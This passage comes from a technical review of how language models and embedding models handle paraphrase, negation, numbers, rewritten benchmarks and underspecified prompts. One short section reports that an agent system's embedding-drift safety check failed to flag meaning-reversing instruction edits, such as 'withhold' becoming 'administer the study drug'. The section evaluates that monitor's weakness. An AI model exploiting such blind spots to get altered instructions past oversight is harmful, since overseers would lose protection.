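Liu and Chu scaled the ResNet vectors to length one before measuring the distance between them, so that distance can't exceed 2. The 70 in Llama must therefore be a raw distance, and the figures for the two networks measure different quantities. Raw distance depends on length as well as direction. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 0.45 apart if both have length 1, and 67 apart if both have length 150.

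Hidden states get longer with depth. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B and compared the last token's hidden state across prompts. The distances between prompts grew through the layers, and the vectors' lengths grew in much the same pattern. The average cosine similarity stayed roughly flat, at about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. These prompts weren't paraphrases of one another, so distances seem to grow with depth for prompts in general. A distance of 70 between paraphrases is therefore hard to interpret without the same figure for unrelated questions.

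The growing length of the hidden states probably doesn't explain all of the increase in distance. According to *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), hidden states grew 4.3-fold over the layers studied in GPT-2 small, 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5-fold in Gemma 2 2B. If growth in Llama 3.2 3B is similar, it can't turn a distance close to 0 into 70, so the directions must have separated too. Some separation is inevitable because many of the prompts end in the same word, "Answer:". Their last tokens start with almost the same vector and can only move apart as attention brings in different wording.

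The gradient partly corrects for length. In models of this design, each layer normalises its input before using it, so the computation depends far more on a hidden state's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains. Doubling the length of every hidden state would double the distances and roughly halve the gradient, so their product would stay about the same. Liu and Chu's curves show this kind of trade-off in some GPT-2 and Pythia models, where the distance drops suddenly at certain layers and the gradient jumps. Longer vectors can therefore account for much of the 70, but not for the rise in the limit.

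### Where the limit breaks down

A different problem with that rise is that the limit fails near the start, where it is lowest. Two prompts ending in "Answer:" have almost the same last vector there, so the formula allows almost no change in the output, yet the outputs differ. The formula uses only that one token's vector and treats everything else as fixed, while in the early layers most of the difference in wording is in the other tokens. The lowest limit should be the most informative, because the change in output for any pair of prompts is the same whichever layer is used to calculate the limit, and a higher limit is only a looser one.

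The dropped remainder also matters because if the distance grows tenfold, the linear part of the change grows tenfold but the leading part of the error grows a hundredfold. Liu and Chu justify dropping the remainder because paraphrases are close in meaning, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the vectors end up far apart. They acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

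Interpretability researchers have tested the same approximation, which they call attribution patching and use to estimate the effect of replacing part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another prompt. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares these estimates with the effects of real replacements. The correlation was weak, with an R² of 0.27, and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), most of the error comes from nonlinear steps in the later parts of the network. Zhang and Wang reduced the error in Llama 3.1 8B by up to 82% by splitting the change into five steps and adding a second-order term at each.

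Linear approximations may work better for paraphrases. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the last token's hidden state in small steps from its value in one prompt to its value in another. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as its last word, the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed, then jumped, then barely changed again. A gradient measured on the flat stretch would miss the jump, so the true change could exceed the limit estimated from that gradient. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost steadily, which a linear approximation fits much better. The paper illustrates this contrast with only three pairs of each kind, and the contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

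### Paraphrases and scrambled words

A different method gives much more reassuring results on paraphrase. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) use representational similarity analysis, which compares how two models arrange the same texts. They give both models the same set of sentences and represent each sentence by the average of its tokens' hidden states. Within each model, they compute the distance between every pair of sentences as 1 minus the correlation between their vectors. They then calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances.

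Suppose the sentences are about a cat, a dog and a tax return. In model A the distances are 0.2 for cat and dog, 0.8 for dog and tax, and 0.9 for cat and tax. In model B they are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. Cat and dog are the closest pair in both models, but the other two pairs are in opposite orders, so the score is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. Multiplying all of B's distances by the same positive number wouldn't change the score.

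Wu and Khosla applied the method to 16 models, from older ones such as BERT to Mistral 7B, using 750 sentences. The average score was 0.47 when both models in a pair read the original sentences and 0.44 when one read paraphrases instead. Putting the words in random order lowered the score to 0.22, and keeping only the content words, also in random order, lowered it to 0.21.

These figures come from the second-to-last layer. In the first layer, scrambled sentences scored nearly as well as the originals and better than paraphrases, as expected, because averaging the vectors of the same words in a different order gives almost the same result. Paraphrases began to score higher than scrambled sentences within the early layers, and they became more similar to the originals in deeper layers. By this measure, models seem to make their representations of paraphrases more alike as they process them.

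The score is less sensitive to meaning than this suggests. Swapping the roles in "The president advised the doctor" changed the event described but barely lowered the score. The exception was changes such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", which lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.18. The models also agreed poorly on fine detail. On web text, the score was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 over close neighbours. A paraphrase can therefore keep a good score while moving a good deal within the right broad region.

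### Why the two measures disagree

Representational similarity analysis does not use the distance between a sentence and its paraphrase, which is the only thing Liu and Chu measure. If a new template shifted every question's vector by (30, 40), each vector would move a distance of 50, but the distances between the questions would not change.

The two studies also use different vectors. Wu and Khosla average over all the tokens, which gives a summary of the sentence. The other study uses the last token's vector, from which the model predicts the next token, and that prediction can depend on the template. Some of the 12 templates end in "Answer:", which makes a letter the obvious continuation, while others stop right after the last option. Some of the distance between the templates' vectors may therefore be a reasonable response to their different endings.

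Evidence from within single models mostly goes against dispersal. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied pairs such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care" in DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters). They checked whether sentences that were nearest neighbours in the original wording stayed close after paraphrasing. Their score uses only the ranks of distances, so longer vectors can't affect it. It was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, and it fell clearly only at the last layer. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B, behaved similarly.

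*TokDrift* (2025) is closer to Liu and Chu's measurement because it compares each text directly with its rewritten version. The texts are computer code, and the rewrites change names or spacing without changing what the program does. The cosine similarity between the two versions started near 0, rose in the middle layers and dropped at the last. Some of the disagreement between this trend and Liu and Chu's comes from where each measurement begins. *TokDrift* takes the vector at the end of the rewritten piece of code, where the tokens usually differ, so the similarity starts low and can rise a lot. Liu and Chu often started from identical tokens, which left plenty of room for the distance to grow.

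### Rewrites against changes of meaning

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) calculates how the hidden states at each pair of token positions vary together, which gives a map of the whole prompt at each layer. On multiple-choice questions, this map becomes simpler in the middle layers and then spreads out again, with new structure linking the answer options. Harmless rewrites changed this late structure strongly, and sometimes more than changes of meaning did, so late hidden states may not mainly track meaning.

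These edits differed in wording as well as meaning, so Eliasof also built pairs with identical token counts. One edit changed "Alice is left of Bob" to "Alice is right of Bob", and the other renamed Alice and Bob as Clara and David. Reversing the relation changed the late structure more than renaming did, in 30 examples for Pythia 2.8B and 20 for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of this difference may arise because the measure separates the correct option from the wrong one, and only the reversal changes which option is correct.

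The middle layers were far more stable, but not because they tracked meaning. Making the instruction more concise barely changed the curve of compression across the layers (the old and new curves had a correlation of 0.999), but neither did replacing the correct answer with a wrong one (0.997). Stability under paraphrase is informative only when a change of meaning has a visibly larger effect, as scrambling did for Wu and Khosla.

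Size can be a confounder in this study too. Prompt length, tokenization, the number and length of the options, and the length of the hidden states together explained 62% of the variation in how far the map spread out again in the late layers, but only 5% of the variation in where it was most compressed.

A format change can also alter a model's answer while the information needed to answer correctly stays intact. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) studied three models that miscounted repeated words and could read the right count from their hidden states. Two of them answered correctly once commas replaced the spaces between the words.

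## Text embedding models on rewritten and translated text

A hidden state inside a generative model can change a lot without changing the prediction much, but embedding search ranks documents by the angle between their vectors and the query's, so any rewording that changes this angle can change the ranking. A text embedding model can therefore fail in two ways. A harmless rewording may move the vector so far that the search misses the document with the answer. The model may also barely register an edit that reverses the meaning, so that the search ranks a contradictory document first.

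### Rewriting a benchmark during the test

The usual test for text embedding models is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public collection of datasets for tasks such as search, clustering and judging how similar two sentences are. Its sentences never change, so a model may have seen them in training, and developers who keep tuning models against them may favour whatever works on that particular wording. In either case, the score would overstate how well the model handles the same content in other words.

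Frank and Afli (2025) tried to remove this advantage in *PTEB* by having a language model, Gemma 3 27B, paraphrase the datasets during the test. Each run produces new sentences, so nobody can train on them in advance. Five embedding models lost an average of 2.7 points on English data over six runs, and four models lost an average of 1.2 points on datasets covering 25 languages. One of the larger losses, 5.8 points, was on sorting bank customers' questions by topic. Frank and Afli suspect that this task depends on keywords that paraphrasing removes, much as synonyms removed the name of Maslow's theory from the MMLU question.

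The size of the drop depends partly on which model writes the paraphrases. Frank and Afli chose Gemma over two alternatives partly because it changed more of the words, although its paraphrases scored slightly lower for similarity of meaning (4.26 out of 5, against 4.39 and 4.44). When they compared all three on one dataset, four of the five embedding models had their largest drop with Gemma's paraphrases.

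### Eight transformations and the human checks

*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) again uses Gemma, but goes beyond paraphrasing to eight transformations, grouped by whether they change wording and style, length, or language. The table shows each transformation applied to "A man is singing and playing a guitar", with the transformation's average quality rating from human raters.

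| Axis | Transformation | Result | Quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and style | Paraphrase | "Someone is performing music by both vocalizing and strumming a guitar." | 4.07 |
| | Translation into another language and back | "A man sings and plays guitar." | 4.10 |
| | Change of style | "An individual is vocalizing musical notes accompanied by strumming a six-string instrument." | 3.95 |
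| Length | Expansion | More than 100 words, in which the man may be busking in a city square | 4.36 |
| | Summary | "Man sings with guitar." | 3.87 |
| | Expansion, then summary | "A musician sings and plays guitar, sharing stories through sound…" | 3.83 |
| Language | Translation, one language for all texts | "Ein Mann singt und spielt Gitarre." | 4.28 (both) |
| | Cross-translation, a random language for each text | German for this sentence, Spanish for the one it is paired with | |

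Three people rated 100 examples of each transformation for quality and again for fluency, giving 4,800 ratings. Frank and Afli kept a transformation if its average mark was at least 3, and all eight passed. But "quality" means carrying out the intended transformation while preserving the meaning, and for an expansion only the core meaning counts. The expansions got the highest mark even though they invent details such as the busking.

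Rewriting can make the benchmark's answers wrong, even if each sentence is rewritten well. One of the datasets, STS-B, contains sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5. A model's score is the rank correlation between its cosine similarities and those ratings. If rewriting changed how similar two sentences are, their old rating would be wrong, and even a perfect model would score lower.

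Frank and Afli therefore asked people to rate 50 of these pairs before and after rewriting. Paraphrasing lowered the average rating only from 2.36 to 2.28, but the ratings of individual pairs moved by 0.65 on average. Most of that movement is probably ordinary disagreement between raters. The new ratings differed from the official ones by an average of 0.79 on the original pairs and 0.74 on the paraphrased ones, so paraphrasing did not increase the difference. Translation increased it slightly, from 0.99 to 1.07. The official ratings also still fit after expansion followed by summary, the only other transformation checked. Expansion alone, summary alone and cross-translation remain untested.

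### What the models lost

The main experiment tested 16 embedding models on 32 datasets in 42 languages and ran every transformation three times. Eleven models took the English tests, nine took the multilingual ones, and four of the 16 took both. The table shows how many points five models lost on each axis in English, and the average loss for all 11.

| Model | Original score | Wording and style | Length | Language |
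|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 | 73.3 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 11.5 |
| F2LLM-v2-4B | 73.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 72.8 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| All-MPNet-Base-v2 | 67.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 30.8 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Embed-8B | 63.2 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 9.0 |
| Average of 11 models | 69.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 16.1 |

Averaged over the three axes, scores drop by 8.4 points on English data and about 2 on multilingual data. Without the language axis, they drop by 4.6 and 2.7 points. The multilingual drop is larger without that axis because translation raised some models' scores. One older multilingual model gained 3.2 points from translation, probably because the datasets include languages such as Zulu and Amharic, and the text was translated into widely used languages such as Spanish and German.

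The drop was also larger on English data when Frank and Afli compared only the four models tested on both English and multilingual data. These models' scores fell by 4.4 points on English data and 2.3 on multilingual data, again excluding the language axis. The English and multilingual tests use different datasets, so something other than language could explain the difference.

Frank and Afli tested three model families in several sizes, one of which ranged from 80 million to 14 billion parameters. Larger models scored higher on both the original and the rewritten texts, and the gap between the two scores stayed at around five points in most cases. However, larger models lost less on the language axis. In the earlier PTEB tests, the smallest of three Qwen3 models had the narrowest gap, 4.2 points compared with 5.0 for the largest.

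Rewriting also changed the models' ranking. On English data, NV-Embed-v2 fell from first place to fourth, and F2LLM-v2-4B took the lead. This reordering comes almost entirely from translation. Averaging only the other two axes leaves all 11 models in their original order, except that two models that started 0.3 points apart swap places.

Rankings on individual datasets were less stable than the overall ranking, which barely changed. Kendall's τ between the original and rewritten rankings averaged 0.74 for wording and style, 0.62 for length and 0.37 for language. The 11 models form 55 pairs, so these values mean that about 7, 10 and 17 pairs switched order. Repeating a transformation with a new random seed switched only one to three pairs, so chance differences between runs can't explain most of the changes. Someone choosing a model for a single task would therefore benefit from testing it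 on reworded examples of that task.

### How much of the loss is the models' fault

The largest drops are the least informative about robustness. All-MPNet-Base-v2 lost 31 points on the language axis because its developers built it for English, and nobody would normally give it Turkish queries. Frank and Afli make the same point and advise leaving the axis out for a system that will only handle English. Cross-translation also changes the task, from comparing two English sentences to matching a German sentence with a Spanish one.

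The effect of length is hard to interpret because summaries remove content and expansions add it. For example, after expansion, the guitarist who sings may be busking in a city square, while the one who only plays is at home. The two texts now describe different scenes, so a model is arguably right to give them a lower similarity than before.

Much of the loss on summaries may come from information the summariser left out, which no embedding model could recover. Three embedding models lost an average of 6.4 points on summaries written by Gemma, which kept 37% of the original words, but 1.3 points on summaries written by Qwen3-8B, which kept 63%.

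That leaves a loss of about four points for changes in wording and style, the axis closest to a meaning-preserving change. All 11 models lost similar amounts, between 3.3 and 4.7 points. They may share the same weakness, but rewrites that dropped a necessary detail would also lower every model's score by about the same amount. The STS-B check makes dropped details a less likely explanation for the loss on similarity ratings, but it doesn't cover tasks such as sorting bank questions, where a single word can decide the category.

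Memorised test data seems a poor explanation for the drop in scores. Scores fell by 8.4 points where records showed that a model had trained on data from an English benchmark, and by 8.8 points where they showed no overlap. If familiar wording had raised the original scores, the drop should be clearly larger where there was overlap. Undisclosed training data could still make this comparison less reliable.

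Frank and Afli offer another argument that bad rewriting isn't mainly to blame. They measure how far a rewrite moves a vector by its embedding drift:

drift = 1 − cos(original, rewritten)

For most transformations, poor rewriting explained little of the drift. The rank correlation between human ratings and drift was only about −0.20, so differences in quality accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in drift. The embeddings of rewrites that people considered faithful still drifted a good deal. The correlation was stronger for translation into another language and back, at −0.47, partly because 5.5% of the results were identical to the input and so had no drift. For expansion followed by summary, it was 0.03.

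This argument is weaker than it looks. Most marks were near the top of the scale, which makes any correlation smaller, and a good expansion is supposed to add material, so it should move the vector. Drift also doesn't necessarily lower scores, since a shift shared by all the texts might leave the rankings unchanged. A more direct test would compare scores on the rewrites that got full marks with scores on the rest.

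### A negated sentence that outranks a paraphrase

The opposite failure is a vector that barely moves when the meaning changes. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives an example that works as a small search. The query is the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", and the collection holds two other sentences. The cosines are from gte-base-en-v1.5, an open embedding model:

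| Sentence in the collection | Cosine with query | Angle | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query's own headline, negated | 0.94 | 20° | 1 |
| "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" | 0.82 | 35° | 2 |

Human raters scored the second sentence's similarity to the query at 0.96 out of 1, but the search ranks the contradiction first. Eight of the nine models that Cao tried on this example made the same mistake, and the ninth scored the two sentences equally.

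The models usually do better than in this example. Across all pairs that people had rated as near-equivalent, the models placed the true paraphrase closer to the original than the negated sentence 77% of the time. They placed the negated sentence closer than a sentence on a different topic in 99% of cases. Most people would want this from a search engine, since a page saying that polar bear DNA does not help fight obesity is still relevant to the topic.

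Comparisons like this one also mix up meaning with wording. Negating a sentence usually adds or changes one word, while a paraphrase replaces most of them. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the two by writing reversals and faithful rewrites that shared about the same number of words with the original. When that overlap was high, the best two of nine model set-ups told reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. When Frias instead compared reversals that kept most words with rewrites that kept few, AUROC was 0 in 13 of 18 tests, meaning that every reversal scored as more faithful than every faithful rewrite. The study is small, with ten pairs for each condition, but it shows how a badly matched test can hide a model's partial ability to detect negation.

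Real inputs aren't matched, though. Frias also examined a safety check in a working AI agent system, which was meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction had drifted by more than 0.4 from the original. It raised no alarm for any of the 15 faithful rewrites or the 56 edits that changed the meaning. One of those edits changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", with a drift of only 0.04.

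### Information that the cosine hides

Cosine similarity weights every entry of a vector equally, so a few entries that record negation can easily affect the score less than many that record topic and wording. In an invented example, a model uses three entries, for topic, wording and whether the sentence affirms or denies. The query is (2, 2, 1), a paraphrase is (2, 0, 1) and the negated query is (2, 2, −1). The paraphrase's cosine similarity to the query is 5 / (3 × √5), or 0.75, and the negated query's is 7/9, or 0.78, so the negated query ranks higher. Doubling the third entry of every vector changes the similarities to 0.82 and 0.33, which puts the paraphrase well ahead.

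Cao's remedy does this with real vectors. Without changing the embedding model, it learns from examples which entries best separate paraphrases from negations, then gives those entries more weight. On a harder benchmark that combines negation with antonyms, weights learned from 200 examples raised the average accuracy of eight models from 59% to 74%, where guessing would get 33%. The vectors evidently contained information that the cosine missed, as with the shop's old refund probe. However, the weights don't transfer well. Those learned on simple negations added only about 2 points on the harder benchmark.

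Numbers are a cleaner test than negation because two sentences can differ only in a figure. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two candidate answers. In this example, one answer gives the stake of an investor called Alice as 20% and the other as 5%. The model gets a question right if the correct answer has the higher cosine similarity to the question.

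Thirteen embedding models averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, compared with 51% for older designs. Accuracy also varied with the format of the number. It averaged 62% on numbers such as 0.8, where the best model got 74%, but was no better than guessing on four-digit integers.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to preserve numerical details. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a vector could record "20%" perfectly and still fail the test. The right answer scores higher only if the vector for "20%" is at a smaller angle to the vector for "over 15%" than the vector for "5%" is. For anyone using the cosine to search financial reports, the result is equally bad whether or not the vector records the number.

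In *How Well Do Text Embedding Models Understand Syntax?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that embedding models also handled sentence structure and relations between concepts poorly, and that earlier evaluations had failed to detect this.

### The cost of making vectors more sensitive

Developers can train an embedding model to place negated sentences farther from the originals, but general retrieval tends to suffer. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) started with a model that rated "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (cosine similarity 0.81) than to a sentence saying there was no doubt about global warming (0.78). They trained it on sentences with negated and hedged versions, such as "I will not go to school" and "I will probably go to school", treating the hedged version as the closer match.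 After training, the two similarities were 0.39 and 0.85, but the model's general retrieval score had fallen from 43.1 to 35.8.

The same training raised its score on NevIR, a benchmark of search with negation, from 8% to 41%. Each NevIR item has two documents that differ only in a negation, and a query for each document. A model must rank the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing gets a quarter of items right. A model that ignores the negation scores lower because it ranks the same document first for both queries, so it always gets one wrong.

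van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, tested many newer systems on these items. All but one of the models that turn each text into a single vector scored below 23%, and the exception, GritLM-7B, got 39%. Models that read the query and the document together did much better, with the best of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, reaching 77%. Training a single-vector model on NevIR brought it to about 50%, but at that point it had almost lost the ability to do ordinary searches. Stopping the training at a point chosen for both abilities kept the NevIR score at 49% and preserved much more of the ordinary performance. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) states the same trade-off in its title, and the edits it considers include swapping subject and object and attaching an adjective to a different noun.

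Using a model to read each document alongside the query is too slow for a large collection, so search engines often use vectors to pick a shortlist and a slower model to rank it. Insensitivity to negation does less harm in this arrangement, because both the affirmative and the negated document will probably make the shortlist, where the second model can tell them apart. But the second model can't recover a document that missed the shortlist because the user worded the query differently.

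## Prompts that leave out instructions or requirements

In the experiments so far, the reworded text was meant to keep everything needed for a correct answer, but real prompts often leave something out. A prompt might include a film review without saying that the task is to label it positive or negative, or it might state the task clearly but omit a dozen other things the developer wants. To measure the effects of such omissions, one experiment compared classification prompts with and without instructions, and another tracked how often models met requirements left out of the prompt.

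### Minimal prompts and instruction prompts

Many studies of prompt sensitivity use short prompts that are modelled on those in the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 and rarely state the task. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues argue that this omission causes much of the sensitivity. They tested this by having models judge the sentiment of film reviews, sort news stories into four topics, and answer MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

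A minimal prompt gives the text and usually the start of a sentence for the model to finish, such as "All in all, the film was". An instruction prompt names the task and the allowed labels, in this case "negative" and "positive". The team used ten prompts of each kind for every task. They reported the average accuracy over the ten and used the standard deviation of the accuracy to measure sensitivity.

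The researchers tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Developers train a base model only to continue text, then train the instruction-tuned version further to follow requests. The table shows some results for the base models, where the label with the highest next-token probability counts as the answer.

| Base model | Task | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
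|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sentiment | 69.2% ± 7.3 | 85.4% ± 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 43.6% ± 14.4 | 57.0% ± 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sentiment | 82.6% ± 5.1 | 77.6% ± 11.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 37.6% ± 12.3 | 41.6% ± 2.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | News topics | 60.5% ± 7.6 | 49.4% ± 3.8 |

Instructions helped Llama 3.1 a great deal on sentiment and MMLU, and almost removed the variation between prompts on MMLU. But they made Llama 3.2 less accurate and less stable on sentiment, and all three base models did worse on news topics with instructions than without.

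Most of the variation in Llama 3.1's MMLU scores came from a few prompts that failed outright. Pecher and colleagues divided the prompts by how much probability the model gave to the answer letters. The minimal prompts with above-average probabilities scored 52.7%, and the rest scored 22.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The overall average was 43.6%, so seven prompts must have been in the higher-scoring group and three in the lower-scoring one. The gap between the two groups accounts for about 93% of the variance.

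Exactly three of the ten minimal prompts end with the question and a line break, with no lead-in such as "Answer:" or "It is", and these are probably the three that failed. All ten instruction prompts for MMLU end in "Answer:", and all ten for sentiment end in "Sentiment:". The model predicts from the last token, so the instruction prompts may get some of their stability from their identical endings rather than from the instructions. Giving both kinds of prompt the same endings would separate the two effects.

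### When none of the labels is likely

After "All in all, the film was", a model gives most of the probability to words like "great" or "dull", so "positive" and "negative" are both improbable. The scoring program compares only the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". If "positive" has a probability of 0.03% and "negative" has 0.02%, the program records "positive". A rewording that raised "negative" by 0.02 percentage points would reverse the answer.

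The measured probabilities fit this account. Llama 3.1 gave "negative" an average probability of 0.6% with minimal prompts and 23% with instructions. For "positive", the figures were 1.9% and 30%. In all 18 combinations of base model, task and prompt type, prompts with above-average label probabilities were more accurate than the others. The correlation between label probability and accuracy was 0.76 in Llama 3.1, but only 0.34 in Llama 2.

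Pecher and colleagues describe decisions based on such small probabilities as more or less random, which goes too far. Under the softmax formula, the ratio between two labels is

p(positive) / p(negative) = exp(z for "positive" − z for "negative")

This ratio depends only on the two labels' scores, not on the probability of other words, so one label can be much more likely than the other even when both have tiny probabilities. On news topics, the labels received only about 0.002% probability on average under the minimal prompts where their probability was lowest, yet Llama 3.1 still classified 66% of the stories correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Under the three failed MMLU prompts, the answer letters received about ten times as much probability, but accuracy was no better than guessing.

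A likely reason for the difference is that "sports" is a more natural word than "business" after a story about football, whatever kind of text comes next. The letter "B" is a sensible continuation only if the model is about to choose an option.

When the models wrote out their answers, minimal prompts did far worse than instruction prompts. Llama 3.1's accuracy on sentiment was 4% with minimal prompts and 73% with instruction prompts. The scoring program accepted a reply only if it contained exactly one of the two labels, so a reply that praised the film in other words got no credit. Much of this gap is a scoring artefact, but listing the labels in the prompt could have prevented it.

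### What worked examples add

Adding two worked examples for each label, a method called in-context learning, shows a model the task without describing it. On minimal prompts, these examples raised the sentiment accuracy of the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 from 84.8% ± 4.0 to 95.1% ± 0.4, and its MMLU accuracy from 51.2% ± 20.7 to 66.7% ± 2.4.

Examples helped base models less reliably. They raised base Llama 3.1's average on sentiment from 69.2% to 75.1%, but the standard deviation almost tripled, to 20 points. Base Llama 3.2's accuracy on the same task fell from 82.6% to 56.6%.

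Pecher and colleagues recommend combining examples with instructions, but their data may not test this combination on sentiment or news. For sentiment, base Llama 3.1's average probability for "negative" was 22.79% with instructions alone and 22.75% with prompts that were meant to include examples as well. The differences were similarly tiny for the other labels and models on both tasks. Several worked examples would normally change a prediction more than that, so perhaps they were never included in these prompts. On MMLU the probabilities did change, and adding examples raised the accuracy of Llama 2 with instructions from 41.6% to 57.4%.

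### The answer in the middle layers

To find where in the network the problem arises, Pecher and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each layer's hidden states. In the middle layers, the probes did nearly as well on minimal prompts as on instruction prompts, although Llama 3.1 showed a larger gap on MMLU. Probe accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell to roughly chance in the last layers. On MMLU, Llama 2's probes were near chance in every layer. They conclude that the models can do the task internally and that missing instructions reduce accuracy near the output.

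The probes give only partial support for this conclusion. A probe learns the task from its training labels, so it receives the information that a minimal prompt leaves out. Its success shows that the hidden states contain the review's sentiment, but not that the model has inferred that the task is to report it. A more telling test would be to train a probe on hidden states from instruction prompts and apply it, without retraining, to those from minimal prompts.

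The last layers probably still contain the information, even though the probes' accuracy drops sharply there. The output layer is also linear, because it scores each token with a weighted sum of the entries of the normalised final hidden state. Comparing the scores of "positive" and "negative" is therefore a kind of linear probe, and it gets 85% of the reviews right in Llama 3.1 when the prompt includes instructions. A trained probe that does no better than guessing on very similar vectors has probably failed to find good weights.

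As with the shop's old refund probe, the information is present but the readout does not detect it. A clearer prompt can often fix this without a new classifier.

### Sixty requirements for three applications

A classification prompt can state its whole task in a sentence or two, but a commercial application may have dozens of requirements, some of which its developer hasn't thought of. Yang and colleagues listed 20 requirements for each of three applications: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Some came from published prompts, and GPT-4o proposed the others by brainstorming or by looking for faults in smaller models' output. A proposed requirement stayed on the list if at least one of three annotators considered it important.

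To measure the effect of stating a requirement, the team had to compare prompts that included it with prompts that didn't, while keeping the prompts equally long. They arranged each application's 20 requirements in a circle, in random order, and gave each prompt ten neighbouring ones. A smaller version with four requirements, two per prompt, would look like this:

| Prompt | Visa rules | Weather warnings | Friendly tone | Public transport |
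|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stated | stated | | |
| 2 | | stated | stated | |
| 3 | | | stated | stated |
| 4 | stated | | | stated |

In this cyclic design, every requirement appears in half the prompts, and every prompt has the same number of requirements. One weakness is that neighbouring requirements usually appear together, while those on opposite sides of the circle never do. If two neighbours conflict, the conflict will affect most of the prompts that include either one.

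Checking the replies took over a million automatic judgments. For each requirement, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote either a short program or a step-by-step plan for checking it, and GPT-4.1-mini carried out the plans. A person reviewed 1,095 of the judgments and agreed with 95.6% of them.

Automatic judges can be much too generous. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) describes a 2025 study in which a judge model scored replies to ten-instruction prompts at 0.657, while checks by a program scored them at 0.213. Yang and colleagues probably reduced this problem by judging one requirement at a time and comparing the verdicts with a person's.

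### What models do without being asked

Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered compliance by an average of 22.6 points across Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement on at least 98% of the test inputs. For example, they often began with a summary or avoided special characters.

The share was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about weather that might disrupt the user's plans. The true difference is probably larger, because under the checking instructions a conditional requirement counted as met whenever it didn't apply.

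Without being told to, models also met 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts, compared with 21.5% of those found by looking for faults in model output. The 21.5% is low partly by design, since smaller models had already failed these requirements. The 65.2% suggests that developers write many instructions for things a model would do anyway.

The 41.1% figure doesn't hold for every application. In two additional tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the corresponding share was only 25.1%.

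Developers usually discover a missing requirement by reading replies and noticing something wrong, which works poorly for conditional requirements. If each reply has a probability p of revealing the problem, the number of replies needed to find it with 95% probability is

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of inputs and the model violates it for half of those. Then 10% of its replies violate it, and a developer would have to read 29 replies carefully to have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

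### Changes to the prompt or the model

Compliance with unstated requirements also varied more from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice that for stated requirements. Some of the variation for stated requirements came from conflicts between them and other requirements. Without the conflicting requirements, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for stated requirements and still 7 to 8 for unstated ones. The prompts differed in which other requirements they stated, so this variation isn't sensitivity to paraphrase. For instance, adding an instruction about tone might change whether a travel adviser mentions visas.

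Models can produce consistent output even when a prompt leaves out requirements. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that programs written from incomplete descriptions were, on average, 2.79 times as inconsistent as those written from complete ones. But for 50% to 73% of the incomplete tasks in one benchmark, depending on the model and the benchmark version, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved identically. Rerunning a prompt will therefore often fail to reveal that details are missing.

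Yang and colleagues studied model updates by running the same prompts on three versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and three of Llama 3 70B. Compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. For example, GPT-4o's August version was 48% less likely than its May version to make product descriptions easy to skim. In the two additional tasks, the rates were 4.3% for unstated requirements and 2.3% for stated ones.

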